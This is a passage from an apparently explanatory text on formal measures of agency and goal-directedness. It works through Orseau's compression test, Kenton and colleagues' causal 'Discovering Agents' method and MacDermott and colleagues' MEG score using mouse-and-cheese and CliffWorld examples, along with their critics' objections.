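Orseau and colleagues apply the same reasoning informally to three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, whereas saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has a clear advantage. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

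The agent description of the Go network is short, but predicting a move from the goal of winning takes a lot of computation. The observer has to work out which moves are best, something the network itself only approximates. Whether the agent description is simpler depends on whether the measure of simplicity includes this computation.

One way to weigh descriptions is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, regardless of how long it takes to run. Suppose a general planning program takes 300 bits and a goal takes 20. A device program that contains both takes about 320 bits and behaves exactly as the agent does. The shortest device description can therefore never be more than about 300 bits longer than the agent description, however long and intricate the behaviour. A 300-bit difference would still favour the agent description by overwhelming odds of 2³⁰⁰ to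 1, but the limit depends on the planner's length in the chosen programming language, and it could be close to zero in a language with a built-in planning command.

Orseau and colleagues suggest the "speed prior" as an alternative, since it also penalises programs for running time. This penalises a device for the time it spends planning internally, but the agent hypothesis incurs no penalty for planning. They acknowledge that almost everything might then look like an agent. As a possible correction, they propose doubling the penalty for each bit of the goal, so that a 20-bit goal has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰. They don't derive this penalty, and the grid experiments don't test it.

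### Very short behaviours and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to using compression as evidence of agency. One is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, the description of its policy is already so short that describing the system by a goal cannot be shorter.

The grid formulas, adapted to two moves, support this. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is always on the right, and the candidate goals are the two squares. If the mouse goes right T times, both mixtures equal 1/(T + 1), so the probability that it is an agent stays at 0.5. Now suppose the cheese changes sides and the candidate goals are reaching it and avoiding it. If the mouse follows the cheese five times to each side, the probability rises to 0.77, but only because the device formula estimates a separate error rate for each side. With one shared error rate, the probability stays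 at about two-thirds however long the mouse continues. The objection is therefore sound for very simple choices but much weaker for a long path through a maze.

The second objection is that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may count accidental success as agency. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

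If the observer recognises that the rock can do only one thing, both mixtures predict it perfectly and the result is 0.5. If the observer lists four possible moves, including staying still, and four goals, one of which requires it, the calculation is the same as for the corridor. The rock gets 0.87 after ten steps and more than 0.99 after a hundred. A prior based on program length would correct this, because "stay still" is one of the shortest possible programs and a goal about water flow is longer.

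That correction doesn't help with a complicated behaviour that someone has copied. A recording of an efficient path, replayed in the same maze, gets the same score as a planner that found the path. All the triangles in the experiments were replays of this kind. An observer could tell the recording from the planner by moving a wall, but this means intervening instead of only watching.

### Every fixed behaviour is optimal for something

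Simon McGregor, who co-wrote the 2018 paper under the name McGregor McGill, later helped prove a result that challenges its approach. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers every possible combination of a goal and an environment that a system might "believe" it is in, and shows that any deterministic policy is the unique best policy for at least one combination. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the policy removes all chance of success. Agents in this sense therefore have no distinctive behaviour that a test could look for. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by the same three researchers, questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

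The theorem is consistent with the grid results and shows how much they depend on the observer fixing the environment and allowing only four goals. If the observer allowed every computable goal, a triangle running in circles could have the goal of following a certain short program, and the agent description would be only slightly longer than the device description. MacDermott and colleagues argue more generally that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude goals that merely "overfit" the behaviour.

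McGregor and colleagues also argue that the mechanical and goal-based descriptions explain the same behaviour and are not competing hypotheses. On that view, 0.87 can't be the probability of a hidden fact about the triangle. Orseau and colleagues largely agree, since they call the probability subjective and say it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. The 0.87 is best understood as a measure of how much an observer with particular resources gains by thinking in terms of goals.

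### The human assumptions

Orseau and colleagues aim for a "mostly non-anthropocentric formalization" of agency. Their test doesn't require language or humanlike beliefs, but it requires a clearly identified system with separate inputs and outputs that change in discrete steps. A badly chosen step length could make an orderly process look random. Four other assumptions also affect the score.

The calculation assumes that someone can list the possible goals, which Rajcic and Søgaard question. A person looking at the grid would easily identify the balloons as possible goals, but a system might instead be keeping some internal quantity steady, and the calculation would then probably classify it as a device.

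The experiments also assume a known environment. The general framework allows an agent to learn about its surroundings, but on the grid the observer computes the best moves from the full map. If a triangle had to search for its balloon, the observer would count every wrong turn as a mistake, as with the person feeling for a heat source under a metal plate.

Near-optimal planning is a third assumption. A triangle that always moved straight toward a balloon would get stuck behind the first wall, and each push against the wall would count as a mistake. Many people would still say the triangle was trying to reach the balloon.

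Finally, the comparison uses only one model of error, in which mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people's mistakes are systematic. If the triangle makes the same mistake ten times where only one move is best, the random-error model lowers the probability of its behaviour by a factor of 3¹⁰, about 59,000, for the repeated choice of direction. A device rule can learn the repeated move with only a small penalty, so a consistent bias counts as evidence against agency. The error model also affects which goal the observer infers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a slightly wrong model of how goals produce behaviour can lead the observer to infer a very wrong goal.

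## A mouse on ice: testing whether behaviour adapts to changed consequences

A planner and a recording of the efficient path it found behave alike until someone moves a wall, and then only the planner adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) uses this difference to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe by accident fails this test. The tester does not need to know in advance which part of a system makes decisions or what its goal is, since the experiments are meant to reveal both.

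### When the best choice flips

In this example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Unlike the mouse in the earlier example, this one doesn't know where the cheese is when it moves.

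A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds the other 30 per cent of the time, so right is the better choice. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the figures swap and left becomes better. If the experimenter also reverses the ice, so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way (p = 0.25), going right succeeds 70 per cent of the time again. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign whenever p or q crosses one half.

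A mouse that goes right, then left, then right again is adapting to the consequences of its movements. One that always goes right does just as well in the first and third conditions, so the two can be told apart only in the second. The change in q also has to be large enough to make left the better choice. If q drops only to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, and even a perfectly adaptive mouse will keep going right.

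### Variables and their mechanisms

To turn this into a general test, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens in a single episode. Each of these variables has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the object-level variables that affect it.

| Object-level variable | What it records | Its mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| D | The direction the mouse chooses | The mouse's decision rule |
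| X | The square where it ends up | The ice (p) |
| U | Whether it gets the cheese | The placement of the cheese (q) |

The object-level arrows run from D to X and from X to U. Researchers who build causal models often assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails for an agent such as the mouse, whose decision rule changes if the ice or the placement of the cheese changes. The *mechanised causal graph* therefore has arrows from both mechanisms to the rule. These arrows run against the order of events, since the mouse chooses before it slips or eats. This is possible because the mouse has already learned about the ice and the cheese.

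An intervention can therefore come before or after the policy is set. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and the mouse learns only from past episodes. Moving the cheese in every episode is a *pre-policy* intervention. It changes a mechanism, and the experimenter measures the result once the mouse's behaviour has settled. Moving the cheese in just one later episode is a *post-policy* intervention. The mouse will go right as usual and probably miss the cheese, which is not evidence against agency.

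The graph must also show which variable is the mouse's goal and which are merely useful for reaching it. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one mechanism to another *terminal* if the second mechanism's response to the first meets two conditions. The response must persist when the experimenter stops the first mechanism's variable from affecting other variables, and it must disappear when the second mechanism's variable no longer affects anything.

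Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The ice no longer matters, so the mouse stops adapting to it, and the arrow from the ice fails the first check. The arrow from the cheese passes because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model to cut off. Now suppose that the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it sets off. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the placement of the cheese, so the arrow from the cheese passes the second check too. By these checks, getting the cheese is the mouse's goal and its position is only a means to it.

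### From experiments to a diagram of agents

The first algorithm builds the mechanised graph. For each ordered pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies the first and draws an arrow if the second changes. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs. The algorithm then runs the two checks on every arrow between mechanisms.

A second algorithm turns this graph into a diagram of decisions and goals. If a terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the first variable is a utility and the second is a decision. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable. A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, so a researcher who already has a diagram can find out which experimental results it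 implies.

In the comments on a post about the work by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But to rule out an arrow, the basic procedure must try every combination of settings for the remaining variables. With 20 variables of two values each, this could take 380 × 2¹⁸ comparisons, or about 100 million. Faster methods exist for graphs that meet extra conditions, and Kenton suggested merging variables when the computation would take too long.

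Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Every agent chooses the best available policy after any change to the mechanisms.
3. An agent that is indifferent between policies always settles the tie in the same way.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
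5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

The proof relies on this last power. The experimenter sets the utility to 1 if the agent picks one option and 0 if it picks the other, and then reverses the rule. An ideal agent must respond by switching options, which lets the experimenter detect the arrow.

The second assumption comes from economics, and people often violate it. So does a heavily trained rat that keeps pressing a lever for a devalued food. The theorem offers no guarantee for systems that adapt clumsily. With weaker assumptions, the method still finds the decisions if the available changes are large enough and the system can respond to them, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

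The first assumption excludes some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot share one utility, the method merges them into a single agent. It can also miss an agent that benefits from its action only through other people's expectations. For example, a shop might weigh goods honestly because customers choose shops by reputation. The weighing affects the customer's utility, and the customer's choice affects the shop's utility, but no object-level path runs from the shop's action to its own utility, so the method would classify the weighing as a chance variable.

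### An actor and its critic

One application clears up a confusion about a common reinforcement learning design, in which an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose the critic predicts 3 for left and 5 for right. The actor goes right, which changes the state of its surroundings, and the reward is 4. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising the critic's prediction for the chosen action, here 5, and the critic as minimising the squared error of that prediction, here (4 − 5)² = 1.

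The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether causal diagrams reliably show what an actor-critic system is trying to influence. One reasonable-looking diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a passive component. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's prediction to the critic's score, so the usual analysis concludes that the system isn't trying to influence either, even though it is designed to obtain reward.

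Experiments on the mechanisms would reveal the error. If the experimenter scored the actor on the negative of the critic's prediction, an actor that adapted would go left. The actor's choice is therefore a decision, and the system contains two agents. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic for an accurate one, so neither has reward as its utility. If the modeller leaves the predictions and the two scores out of the graph, it shows a single agent that acts to influence both the state and the reward.

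Each diagram is correct at its own level of detail. Here the goal of getting reward belongs only to the whole system, though people tend to expect a goal to belong to a particular part. Kenton expected, without proof, that merging variables would change the number of agents in a diagram but not whether it contained any.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat passes Powers's test for a controlled variable, but it fails this one. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it.

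"Discovering Agents" treats reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a world where actions had different consequences would usually produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy generally does not count as one, because it can no longer change.

In the discussion of the post, Tom Everitt, a co-author, extended this reasoning to reflexes. He traced the spinal reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution", because evolution under other conditions would have given people other reflexes. He wanted to develop a separate notion of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency from whatever made them. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objected in his critique of Kenton and colleagues that most people think of an agent as a physical object, and that a system combined with the process that created it is a very strange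 object.

Including the creation process also makes it easy for an object to qualify as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and the correctness of its readings. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility. They accept that these labels depend on which variables are included. But a thermometer doesn't steer anything, so a positive result of this kind shows only that something shaped the object for a purpose, not that the object has a purpose of its own.

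A frozen policy poses the opposite danger. A robot whose training has ended may still find its way around obstacles it has never met, and may do so in pursuit of something its designers did not intend. Retraining it in a series of altered worlds would show what the training process selects for, but not what the existing policy would steer the robot toward in conditions its training never covered. Concern about those conditions motivated the search for agents.

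### A language model whose weights stay fixed

Experience can change a language model's behaviour through its weights or through its context, the text it is processing. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the context can include a record of what it has already tried. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the model's policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ stands for the weights and c for the context.

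Whether the model can count as an agent depends on how the tester classifies c. If the context is an input, the model follows one fixed rule from texts to actions and, like the thermostat, does not qualify. If the accumulated context is part of the mechanism, the rule that connects the present situation to an action changes with experience, and the model can qualify. The second choice seems better for a model that works on a long series of tasks, because any learner, including the mouse, follows a fixed rule if its whole history counts as input.

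A model can adapt a great deal by using information in its context, without any change to its weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a model 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. With frozen weights and no memory of earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. With records of its earlier attempts in the context, the best result was 49.4 per cent, and training the weights as well raised this only to 51.6 per cent. However, the environments did not change, so these gains show that the model learned how they worked, but not that it would notice if they began to work differently.

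*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* comes closer to reversing the ice. Zeng and Wang (2026) showed people and language models nonsense words such as "baf" and "zir". For each word, the correct answer, "left" or "right", earned $5 or $25, and the other earned nothing. At some point, all the correct answers reversed without notice. The models received the history of earlier trials as text. After the reversal, a learner that treats each word separately must get every word wrong once, whereas one that infers a general reversal needs only one mistake.

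Zeng and Wang picked out sessions in which accuracy on the trial after a single error was above chance. In these sessions, the models answered about 80 per cent of those trials correctly, against more than 90 per cent for people. Because of how the sessions were chosen, the 80 per cent is not a typical result. Such sessions were less common among models than among people, and in the other sessions the models recovered slowly. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) also found that LLMs adapted rigidly.

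A model that switches may still only be continuing a pattern in the text. As a control, based on the second check for a terminal arrow, the tester could give rewards at random, regardless of the model's answers, and say so in the history. A model that was adapting because of the rewards its answers bring should then stop adjusting its answers to past rewards, but one that was continuing a pattern might keep switching.

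### Who labels the variables?

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a modeller can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. The algorithms find an agent only if the model includes those variables, although the mouse is the same either way. Ryan Carey raised a similar problem in response to the post. He said that someone must decide what counts as a policy before applying the method to a physical system, and he doubted there was a right answer for a spinal reflex, or for an ant that fights to save its queen.

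Everitt replied that repetition supplies the labels. If a program repeatedly chooses among slot machines, its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first. Removing the first round's choice and winnings from the graph leaves a direct arrow from that round's payout mechanism to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds gives an arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy, as in the mouse's graph. The modeller only has to identify the choices and the winnings.

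This works if the policy changes between rounds and stays fixed within them. Leventov objected that a person who reflects can change policy mid-interaction in response to a single event. Language models sometimes do the same in Zeng and Wang's task. The tester can call each trial a round, but an unfamiliar system may have no natural unit of this kind, and the tester's choice of unit determines which of the system's changes count as learning.

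Leventov also denied that the method could discover agents from empirical data. Everitt answered that its main value is conceptual. He thinks that being able to run the experiment in principle is enough to ground arguments about agents.

### Degrees of adaptation

The algorithms draw an arrow if the response changes at all. A mouse that goes right 51 per cent of the time before the cheese moves and 49 per cent afterwards gets the same arrow as one that switches completely. MacDermott and colleagues object to this yes-or-no answer because they regard goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

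*Agency from a causal perspective*, by several of the same researchers (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), proposes finer measures of adaptation: how quickly a system adapts, how effectively, to how many kinds of change in its environment, and to how many changes of goal. Effectiveness is easy to calculate for the mouse. After the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that never adapts succeeds 30 per cent of the time and one that adapts fully succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that now goes left three times in four succeeds 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 per cent of the time, which is three-quarters of the way from no adaptation to full adaptation.

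### Getting the news to the system

All of these measures assume that the system can find out what has changed. An experimenter can tell a person that the floor now works in reverse, ask whether they have understood, and look for a change on their next move. A mouse has to learn from repeated trials, and the number it needs varies. Going right succeeds 70 per cent of the time before the cheese moves and 30 per cent afterwards. An ideal learner that knew these were the only two possibilities, and initially thought them equally likely, would need about nine trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the cheese had moved. On ice that is almost random (p = 0.55), the success rates are 54 and 46 per cent, and the learner would need about 230 trials to reach the same odds. An experimenter who stopped after fifty might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

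With an unfamiliar architecture, the experimenter may not know which signals the system can register, how long it retains them or how many repetitions it needs. A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. As a control, the experimenter can test whether the system can learn anything through the chosen channel, for instance that one signal regularly follows another. If it can, but still ignores a change in what its own actions do, the failure is stronger evidence against goal-directed agency.

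Waiting longer doesn't always help, because it can change what the experiment tests. As *Agency from a causal perspective* notes, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time. If an experimenter poisoned the attractive end of a channel, a single bacterium might well keep swimming toward it until it died. After enough generations, the lineage might avoid that end, but the experiment would then have tested the lineage rather than the individual cell.

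## A mouse and cheese: scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A robot with a frozen policy generally fails Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, because its policy no longer changes, whatever an experimenter does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, can still score the robot, because it measures how much better an observer can predict the existing policy by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random.

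### Predicting imperfect behaviour from a goal

MEG grew out of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI safety* as trying to deduce from an agent's behaviour the utility it is in effect maximising. This requires a rule for predicting behaviour from a goal that allows for the agent's mistakes. Brian Ziebart's *maximum causal entropy* method of 2010 provides one that assumes as little as possible beyond the goal.

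*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a choice is. If the options have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A choice that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. "Causal" means that the calculation conditions each decision only on the information the system has when it makes that decision.

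In Ziebart's method, the observer lists some features of outcomes, such as the length of a journey and the number of hills on it, and records their averages in the observed behaviour. The observer then looks for the policy that reproduces those averages and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision it has the form

P(action | situation) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)

where each f is the expected value of a feature after the action. The observer reads the weights w as a utility function. A large negative weight on hills, for example, suggests that the traveller dislikes them.

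This method estimates which goal a system has. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure to what extent a system has a goal, and to test any utility function, including ones that are not weighted sums of features.

### From a causal model to a score

Their example is the mouse that approaches the cheese eight times in ten. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw a causal model, here the one that links the position of the cheese (S), the movement (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T).
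2. Name a candidate decision, here D, and a target, here T. Choose a utility function for the target, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
3. For every level of expected utility that some policy could attain, here every number from −1 to +1, find the most random policy that attains it.
4. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour, and subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

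In symbols, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The maximum runs over the policies π′ from step 3, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. Pa_D is whatever the decision depends on, which for the mouse is the position of the cheese, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

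Step 3 uses the most random policies because the goal explains every pattern in them. Many mice have an expected utility of 0.6. One always succeeds when the cheese is on the right and succeeds six times in ten when it is on the left. Wanting cheese doesn't explain this bias toward the right. The most random policy with the same expected utility succeeds eight times in ten on both sides.

For a single decision, the policies in step 3 follow the Boltzmann model, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × utility). To match the mouse, the *rationality parameter* β has to satisfy

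e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so e^2β = 4 and β = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The policy with this β gives each approach a probability of 0.8 and each retreat a probability of 0.2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always approaches the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal, and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

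MacDermott and colleagues label the best-fitting policy 0.8, which is the probability of getting the cheese. Their notation calls for the expected utility, which is 0.6. The slip does not affect the score.

The score measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour favours the goal-based prediction over chance. Each trial with the 80 per cent mouse adds 0.19 nats of evidence on average, so about 24 trials give odds of 100 to 1. A perfect mouse passes those odds in seven trials. MEG compares the goal-based prediction only with chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared it with a mechanical rule. A simple reflex that turns the mouse toward the smell of cheese therefore gets the maximum MEG score.

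### What the score guarantees

Utility functions have no natural units, so scoring the cheese +2 and its absence −2 describes the same goal as +1 and −1. But putting the doubled numbers directly into Ziebart's formula changes the prediction. A perfect mouse's average log-probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018, as if it had become more goal-directed. The 80 per cent mouse's would fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which makes the goal a worse predictor than a coin toss. MEG avoids this by fitting β separately for each utility function. When the utilities double, the best β halves, and the 80 per cent mouse's score stays at 0.19. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the score unchanged.

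The score is never negative, because a random policy is always among the candidates in step 3. Its upper limit is the sum of log |D| over all decisions, which is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.9 for ten such choices. A policy reaches the limit if it is the only optimal one. If several policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal, because a system is more likely to do so by chance.

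A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with β at minus infinity, because missing the cheese every time is as hard to do by accident as getting it every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying the score by the sign of the difference between the mouse's expected utility and a random mouse's would make it negative, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. The unsigned score also seems better for detecting agency, since a system that reliably works against a goal is not acting aimlessly.

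Finally, no system can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance.

### When nobody knows the goal

An investigator may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore calculate MEG for every utility function in a class, such as all utility functions of a chosen target variable, and take the highest score. For the mouse and the cheese there are effectively only three, which assign higher utility to cheese, higher utility to no cheese, or equal utility to both. The first two always give the same score, and the third gives zero.

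The target must include something the decision affects, but it may also include other things. A system that follows instructions might fetch cheese one time and avoid it another. It would look aimless if the target were only the cheese, so the investigator has to include the instruction as well.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about goals that are means to other goals. If a mouse's movements affect its hunger only through the cheese it gets, then its score for the cheese, allowing any utility function, is at least as high as its score for hunger. An investigator therefore need not follow consequences far into the future, because a system that steers next week's outcomes through tomorrow's will also appear to have goals for tomorrow. But the theorem also means that the score cannot show that the mouse wants the cheese only as a means.

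### The calculation for longer tasks

In a Markov decision process, a move can matter for its effects many steps later. The most random policies still have the Boltzmann form, but with a "soft" value in place of the immediate utility. The algorithm finds these values by working backward from the last step. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus the expected value of the next state, where a state's value is

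V = (1/β) log Σ exp(β × value of each available action)

This is close to the value of the best action when β is large, and depends more on the other actions when β is small.

To find the best β, the algorithm starts with a guess and compares the expected utility of the actual policy with that of the soft policy. It then changes β in proportion to the difference, raising it if the actual policy does better and lowering it if the soft policy does better. For the 80 per cent mouse, the soft policy's expected utility at β = 0 is 0, which is 0.6 below the actual policy's. If the algorithm adds the whole difference each time, β goes from 0 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, and settles at 0.69.

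Each adjustment uses only one fact about the actual policy, its expected utility, so two policies with the same expected utility on a given task get the same score for that goal, however differently they behave. The mouse with a bias toward the right scores 0.19, the same as the mouse without one. For a known goal, MEG measures performance on a new scale. A system that tries hard but lacks ability will therefore score low. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing a system's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

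If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search may miss the best solution, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

Neither version needs an explicit causal model, and recorded episodes can be used in place of the system's policy. But the investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. This is easy when a language model is navigating a simulated grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses more direct scores in that setting, including the share of moves that are optimal. This share fell as the grids became larger and the obstacles denser, which may reflect the model's ability as much as its pursuit of the goal.

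### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On three moves in ten, wind also pushes the system up one square. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. In the other, they made the policy act at random some of the time. For the unknown-goal version, they used a small neural network to assign a utility to each square.

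| Policy | Score for the actual reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |

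Making the goal easier generally lowered the score for the actual reward, though the fourth square raised it slightly. Doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. The score with the goal unknown stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. The network could therefore find a utility function that rewarded only those squares and predicted the behaviour better than the actual reward did. In the first row the network did slightly worse than the actual reward, so the search does not always find the best explanation.

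The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 seems too large for one random move in ten. It probably comes from the Boltzmann model, which predicts that a system pursuing its reward will make disastrous mistakes much less often than harmless ones. A policy that sometimes steps at random next to a cliff makes both kinds equally often. The best-fitting β has to be low to account for the falls, so the model predicts many mistakes elsewhere that the policy does not make. The neural network can partly avoid this by learning utilities that penalise falls less.

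### No cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition with odd versions of the mouse's world. In one version there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition counts any system as directed toward anything outside its influence.

MEG gives this mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This reply is unconvincing because the score measures the amount of evidence rather than ranking behaviours, and here there is no evidence. The example does show a different limitation, which is that a mouse methodically searching a grid without cheese also scores zero for getting cheese, as would a person searching for the Holy Grail. The investigator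 could detect the search only by choosing another target, such as the number of squares the mouse has inspected.

In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the definition gives a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the result about causal influence may not apply, since one can draw an arrow from the mouse's movement to its final position, but the score is zero with or without the arrow. They are right that the choice of variables matters. If the investigator also recorded the time of arrival, a mouse that chose the quicker route to the black hole could score above zero.

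The objection about interaction is harder to answer. Suppose two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see the other's decision. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop in the causal graph, so the usual formula for the probability of an episode no longer applies. If mouse A moves away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may be anticipating B's reasoning. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

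None of MEG's propositions covers this situation. An investigator can remove the loop by dividing time more finely, so that each mouse responds to the other's previous move. B's policy can then be treated as a fixed part of A's surroundings, and a bluff would count as goal-directed if it made B leave the cheese to A. But the score would hold only for that opponent. If B learns from A's bluffs, A's surroundings depend on A's own policy, so the investigator has no single environment in which to compare policies.

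### Cheddar or any cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection concerns goals that differ only in detail. If n statements describe a goal, one can always add another statement. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse may want cheese, or only cheese with olives, and it is unclear whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it.

MEG can distinguish two similar goals, such as getting cheese and getting cheddar, if the experiment varies the detail that separates them. Suppose half the trials use cheddar and half use brie, and the mouse always approaches cheddar but moves at random when it sees brie. It gets the cheese in 75 per cent of all trials, so its score for cheese in general is 0.13. Its score for cheddar is 0.35, because that goal predicts that the mouse will always approach cheddar and will move at random when it sees brie. If every trial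 had used cheddar, both goals would have scored 0.69.

An investigator can vary only some of the details, and the most specific goal that fits is not necessarily the right one. In CliffWorld, the policy that was optimal for four goal squares scored 18.9 for its actual reward and 35.4 for the network's narrower goal. The experimenters knew what they had optimised the policy for, but an investigator studying an unfamiliar system would probably have accepted the narrower goal.

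Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They do not reject such measures, but they want researchers to state their assumptions, and they favour studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents. MacDermott and colleagues already accept part of this. They say that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. The score is objective in the sense that two investigators will calculate the same one for the same policy if they agree on the variables, the options and the class of utility functions, but the mathematics does not determine which variables they should choose.

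### Choices made before the calculation

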